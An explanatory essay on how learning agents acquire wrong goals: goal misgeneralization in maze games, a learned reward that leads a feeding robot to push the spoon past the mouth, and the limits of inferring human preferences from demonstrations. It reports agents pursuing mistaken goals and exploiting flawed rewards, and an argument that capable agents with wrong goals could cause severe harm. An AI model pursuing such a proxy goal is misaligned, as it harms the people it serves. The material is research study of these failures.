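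If a mouse earns 1 point for finding the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 999 of every 1,000 mazes, a mouse that always goes to that corner averages 0.999 points. The maximum is 1, so ordinary training, which tries to raise the average, can add at most 0.001. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when levels that distinguish the two goals are this rare, a policy can be nearly optimal in training and still pursue the wrong goal in use.

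Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible policy's score on a level and the agent's score. A second program, the adversary, chooses the training levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to make that regret as small as it can. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the mouse learns to look for cheese. An adversary that chose levels only for their low scores might pick mazes where the cheese is walled off, which would teach the mouse nothing. Regret is zero in those mazes because no policy could do better. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score on any mixture of the available levels.

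In experiments with three simple maze games, ordinary training taught the agent the right goal only when revealing levels made up about 10% of the training levels in two games and 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method tested worked with 1%, and some worked with less.

The proof assumes a perfect adversary, which real ones are not. Most of the methods can only repeat revealing levels that have already appeared, so they fail if such levels are extremely rare. A version that edits levels worked even when it started with no revealing levels, but only if its edits could create them.

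Regret is also hard to measure, because the best possible score is usually unknown. The practical version uses the highest score the agent has achieved on the level instead. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, high scores on the revealing levels were so rare that this estimate was misleading, and the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training.

The method also needs a reward that remains correct in unusual situations. A robot that learns only from demonstrations has no reward from which to calculate regret. Its engineers could apply the same idea by asking for demonstrations in scenes where the likely goals call for different actions, such as after someone swaps the mugs.

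### A learned reward that prefers the wrong behavior

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. When engineers have to estimate the reward, the estimate can also be wrong. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this with comparisons instead of demonstrations. They generated pairs of simulated robot movements, used a known true reward to label the better one in each pair, and trained a network on 52,326 comparisons to estimate a reward. They then trained a robot by reinforcement learning to maximize the estimate.

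| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The spoon's distance from the mouth and its position in front of it were therefore correlated, and the network based its reward on position instead of distance. It correctly scored a spoon at the mouth (roughly 0) above one 10 cm in front of it (roughly −10), but it gave a spoon 10 cm past the mouth an even higher score, roughly +10. The robot that maximized this reward moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

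The robot learned competently, but the learned reward ranked the wrong behavior higher. Under that reward, the robot's behavior scored 277, while the behavior of a robot trained on the true reward scored only 124. Reinforcement learning searches for the behavior that scores best, so it found the wrong one.

Removing irrelevant inputs helped a lot in the reaching task, where the robot had learned to spin its arm because high speed coincided with high reward. It did not help in the feeding task, where the spoon's position was relevant but the network had used it wrongly. Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the robot for straying from the recorded movements, but performance got even worse.

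Rewards that a robot infers from demonstrations have the same weakness. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to work out from an instruction which features of a scene matter, then trains the reward to ignore the others. If the instruction is vague, the language model uses the demonstrations to clarify it. That could settle whether the mug's color or its position matters, but a reward can depend on the right feature and still be wrong, as in the spoon example.

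### Which mistake does the most harm

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats a mistaken reward like the one in the feeding task as causal confusion during reward learning. The cloned robot that takes the wrong mug, the CoinRun agent and the feeding robot all confused two things that appeared together in training, but the confusion leads them to behave differently.

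The cloned robot has a bad rule for choosing movements, like the car that brakes only when its dashboard light is on. If someone put a box in front of the left mug, the robot would probably bump into the box, because it has learned a movement rather than how to get the mug. Its mistakes usually resemble something a demonstrator once did, but at the wrong time or with the wrong object. That limits the harm in a kitchen, but on a road, failing to brake once can kill someone.

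The CoinRun agent can get around obstacles it has never seen while heading to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues argue that this may be more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Their argument is about more capable systems, and the experiment didn't show it, since the agent only missed a coin. The mistake is also fairly easy to correct once someone notices it, because the reward is right and more training on varied levels moves the agent towards the coin.

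More training has the opposite effect when the reward is wrong. Training led the feeding robot away from the recorded movements and into situations where the reward was most mistaken, and a better optimizer would find those situations faster. At the same level of ability, a wrong reward is probably the most harmful of the three mistakes. It can also produce behavior that the demonstrators never showed and the engineers didn't think to forbid.

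The consequences of a wrong reward are at least easy to look for. An engineer can maximize the learned reward in a simulator and see the robot's spoon go past the mouth before the robot feeds a real person.

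## What demonstrations alone cannot reveal about a goal

An engineer who sees a feeding robot move the spoon past a person's mouth can tell that the reward is wrong, because the engineer already knows what feeding is for. A learner that has only demonstrations can reject a goal only when the demonstrated behavior doesn't fit it. Some goals are not identifiable from behavior, which means that no amount of behavioral data would single them out.

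### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate a harmless kind of ambiguity from a harmful one. Suppose one reward function gives an agent 1, 2, 3 or 4 points for each step it spends in one of four places, and another gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Subtracting 1 from the first and dividing by 3 gives the second, much like converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. An agent would behave the same way under either reward in every possible environment, so it doesn't matter which one the learner picks. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. (Their tasks never end. If an agent could end the task, an extra point for every step would be a reason to carry on.)

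Experimental unidentifiability, the harmful kind, arises when two rewards lead to the same behavior in the environments the learner has seen but not in others. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x and stays there. If it also passes through square y whenever that doesn't make the trip longer, then x may be the only square worth anything, or y may be worth a little too.

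Moving the walls can settle this. Suppose each step of delay cuts the value of a reward by a fifth, and the agent chooses y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. Then y must be worth at least $0.8^7$, or about 21%, of the value of x. If moving the walls puts x 10 steps away while y stays at 4, and the agent now chooses x, then y is worth at most $0.8^6$, or about 26%, of the value of x.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design any environment can measure the whole reward function from the agent's choices. The experimenter first finds the best and worst places by having the agent choose between pairs. For every other place, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best place or the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of leading to the best place, its reward for staying is 30% of the way from the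 worst place's reward to the best's. One environment can hold a separate choice for every place, so measuring 100 places to within a thousandth of the range between worst and best takes about 24 environments.

Real experimenters have less freedom to change the environment. Amin and Singh simulated this with a 10-by-10 maze to which they could only add walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point each, and the rest were worth nothing. Even with the most informative single maze they tried, the inferred reward was off by more than 5 points on at least one square.

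New environments remove this kind of ambiguity because two rewards that differ in more than form must lead to different optimal behavior in some environment. But the learner can use that difference only if the agent acts optimally for its reward, and Amin and Singh assume that it always does.

### Three explanations of one walk

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which stands for everything that turns wishes into actions, including the person's biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to work out both parts. The walker who goes around a puddle could be any of these people:

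- someone who chooses well and dislikes wet shoes
- someone who loves wet shoes and always chooses the worst available option
- someone who has no preferences and follows a fixed habit of going around puddles.

A robot built to help this person might lay a plank over the puddle if the first explanation is right, or flood the path if the second is. If the third is right, the robot would have nothing to help with.

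Any behavior, however foolish, is consistent with several different goals, depending on how rational we assume the person is. Suppose the reward $R_\pi$ gives 1 point for whatever action the person takes in each situation and 0 for every other action. A perfectly rational person with this reward would do exactly what the real person does. So would a perfectly anti-rational person with the reward $-R_\pi$, and so would someone with a reward of zero and the right habits. Under the first explanation, a beginner who loses every game of chess wants to make exactly those losing moves and chooses them perfectly.

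Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more demonstrations don't help. Swapping two mugs distinguishes the goal "red" from the goal "left" because the person would then move differently under each goal. The walker's three explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, so no such change can distinguish them.

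Whatever a learner in this position does, its loss under some reward it can't rule out is at least half the worst possible loss. This follows from a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Suppose the shortest program for everything a person would do is a million bits long. Any correct explanation also produces that behavior, so it can't be much shorter. The habit explanation needs the same million bits plus a short instruction to ignore the reward, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanations that use $R_\pi$ and $-R_\pi$ are about as simple too.

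Favoring simplicity also doesn't help distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few bits to the explanation and leaves the behavior unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. In one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would need numbers for effects like these. If those numbers made the sensible explanation 100 bits longer than the habit, a rule that halves an explanation's starting probability for every extra bit would make it $2^{100}$ times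 less likely.

This part of the argument is open to doubt, because the shortest description of a person's behavior may itself refer to goals and plans. The sensible explanation could then be about as short as the others, but its length still wouldn't be a reason to prefer it.

The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer is one character long, but only if they already knew that answer. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

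### What an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behavior, which they call normative assumptions. Observation alone can't supply them. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so since the theorem applies to people too, they must share some assumptions of this kind. One would be the principle of rational action, which may guide infants watching an adult light a lamp.

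Some of these assumptions are modest. Suppose the walker goes around the puddle on nine mornings out of ten. Under Boltzmann rationality, the walker's reliability multiplied by the advantage of the detour must equal $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. A reliability of 1 and an advantage of 2.2 fit, but so do a reliability of −1 and an advantage of −2.2, which describe a walker who prefers wet shoes but usually acts against that preference. Requiring reliability to be positive rules out the second explanation, and hardly anyone would object to that requirement. The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumption, but not that it needs a complete theory of human irrationality.

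Modest assumptions about a demonstrator handle random slips better than systematic mistakes. A learner that assumes mistakes are random will treat a mistake someone makes every day as something they want. It could copy human judgments about which actions are mistakes, but those judgments vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently, and an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

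A learner could also ask the walker. But the theorem applies to speech too, since speech is a kind of behavior. The walker might say "I hate wet shoes" out of habit, or might always say the opposite of the truth. The learner therefore has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This assumption is reasonable, and it makes speech very good evidence of how the walker feels about puddles. Speech is less useful for fine distinctions, because what people say about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

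The process that produces the behavior is another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand but faces a confident opponent, Bob. She calls his bet. She may want to win and expect to because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to because he is confident. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show which estimate of her chances she used. Even then, the reader would have to know that a variable labeled "probability of winning" represented that probability, and human brains have no such labels.

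### When the model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong

Engineers make assumptions about demonstrators, so in practice it matters how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the standard models. The assumption that people always act optimally is not robust to any error, while Boltzmann rationality is more robust. If the learner assumes the demonstrator is twice as reliable as they really are, all the inferred rewards are half as large, but the best actions stay the same. To recover the best course of action, the learner needs only a demonstrator who takes every action some of the time and the best ones most often.

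Wrong assumptions about patience are more serious. If each step of delay cuts a reward by a fifth, the agent's choices in the maze imply that y is worth 21% to 26% as much as x. If each step cuts it by only a tenth, the same choices imply that y is worth 48% to 53% as much. Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small error about patience can badly distort the inferred reward. On their scale, where 0 means that two rewards are equivalent and 1 is the greatest possible difference, no method based on the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5 in the inferred reward.

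A made-up example shows how a tiny error can have a large effect. Suppose an agent gains 900 points for entering a room and loses 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If each step of delay multiplies a reward or loss by 0.9, the later loss counts as 900 points at the time of entry and cancels the gain. Passing through the room then makes no difference to the agent's total, so its behavior reveals nothing about these amounts. With a multiplier of 0.89, however, passing through gains the agent 10 points, and with 0.91 it loses 10. If everything else in the task is worth only 1 point, this gain or loss determines whether the agent passes through the room.

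Small errors about what each action leads to can also distort the inferred reward. For the same reason, a reward inferred in one environment may fail in a slightly different one, even if the model of the demonstrator is exactly right.

These are worst cases, and few real goals resemble the room with the entry bonus. The model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers could assign costs to only 22 features, which made large amounts that happen to cancel unlikely. Skalse and Abate concede something similar about another of their results, that tiny errors in the observed behavior can also mislead a learner. Their proof uses agents that hardly care about anything. If an agent goes left 50.1% of the time, a measurement of 49.9% reverses its apparent preference, but the choice hardly matters to that agent.

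Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the demonstrator led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors.

### The unused gym membership

The standard models assume that each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. Human choices seem to fit hyperbolic discounting better, in which a reward $t$ steps away is divided by $1 + kt$ for some constant $k$. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits afterwards, and 0 for going home.

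With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so the person goes home. An observer who assumed ordinary discounting and flawless choices would have to conclude that the person doesn't mind paying for a membership and never using it.

Knowing how the person discounts doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited data on such an agent's behavior can leave the best policy for it undetermined. The gym example helps explain why. Someone who foresaw the change of mind would not buy the membership and would go straight home, just like a person who gets nothing out of exercise. But only the first person might welcome a friend who dragged them to the gym.

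### Acting on the average of the goals that fit

A learner that can't identify the demonstrator's goal still has to choose how to act. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes acting on the average of all the rewards that fit the demonstrations, called the reward centroid. The alternatives are to pick one reward that fits, which may be the wrong one, or to prepare for the worst of them, which can be too cautious.

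Suppose a learner thinks it equally likely that the walker was avoiding the puddle or protecting the grass, and that stepping on the grass loses 10 points if the grass is what matters. On a dry day, crossing the grass loses 5 points on average, so the learner takes the detour if it loses only 2. The learner needs to plan only once, using the average of the possible rewards, because a plan's score under that average reward equals its average score across all of them.

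The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. If all rewards between −1 and 1 get equal weight, some policies start out more likely than others because more of those rewards favor them. Lazzati and Metelli therefore chose a range of rewards that makes every policy equally likely before the learner has seen anything.

With that choice, a learner that knows nothing about the goal beyond the demonstrations and averages over the possible rewards gets a reward for copying the expert. If the expert always acts optimally, the average reward, after rescaling, is 1 for taking the expert's action in a situation the expert visited and 0 for any other action there. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's $R_\pi$, the reward for doing whatever the person did. For one kind of noisy expert, the average is the log probability of the expert's action, which also appeared as a reward inside fine-tuned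 language models.

The resulting policy still differs from a cloned one because the learner plans. Lazzati and Metelli compared the two in a 10-by-10 grid where an expert moved right for a few squares and stopped. They then reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the learner right, and in some tests made part of the grid forbidden. The cloned policy repeated the expert's action on squares the expert had visited, moved at random elsewhere, and could enter forbidden squares. Lazzati and Metelli describe its results as "quite meaningless". The policy based on the average reward avoided forbidden squares, returned to where the expert had been, and repeated the expert's actions there. A policy based on a randomly chosen reward that fit the demonstrations behaved little like the expert.

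The comparison is weak evidence against cloning. It consists of pictures of a few small grids, without scores, and a cloned neural network would usually extend the expert's pattern to unvisited squares instead of moving at random. It's also unclear that the new policy did what the expert would have wanted. Its reward is higher for pressing "right" where the expert did, even though the button now moves the learner the other way. That makes sense only if the expert cared about pressing the button rather than reaching the destination.

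### How far copying escapes

Behavioral cloning avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in the situations the recordings cover. A walker who likes dry shoes, one who likes wet shoes and one who acts from habit all go around the puddle, so a policy can copy the walker without anyone identifying which of the three it is or assuming how patient or rational the walker is. But a policy cloned from the gym customer would copy the mistake of buying the membership and then going home.

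Cloning also relies on assumptions in situations the recordings don't cover, because the policy's behavior there depends on the network's design and training. But these assumptions are easier to test. If a cloned policy does the wrong thing on a dry morning, someone can record the walker in those conditions and add the recording to the training data. No recording of the walker could show that a robot had wrongly inferred that the walker loves wet shoes.

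Demonstrations in a new situation require a demonstrator who can act in it. Nobody can record a person steering a robot arm with joints that no human has, or doing a task better than any human can. Even where a recording is possible, it shows what the person would do, which may differ from what they would want a more capable helper to do. For example, a chess beginner who asks for help presumably wants better moves than their own.
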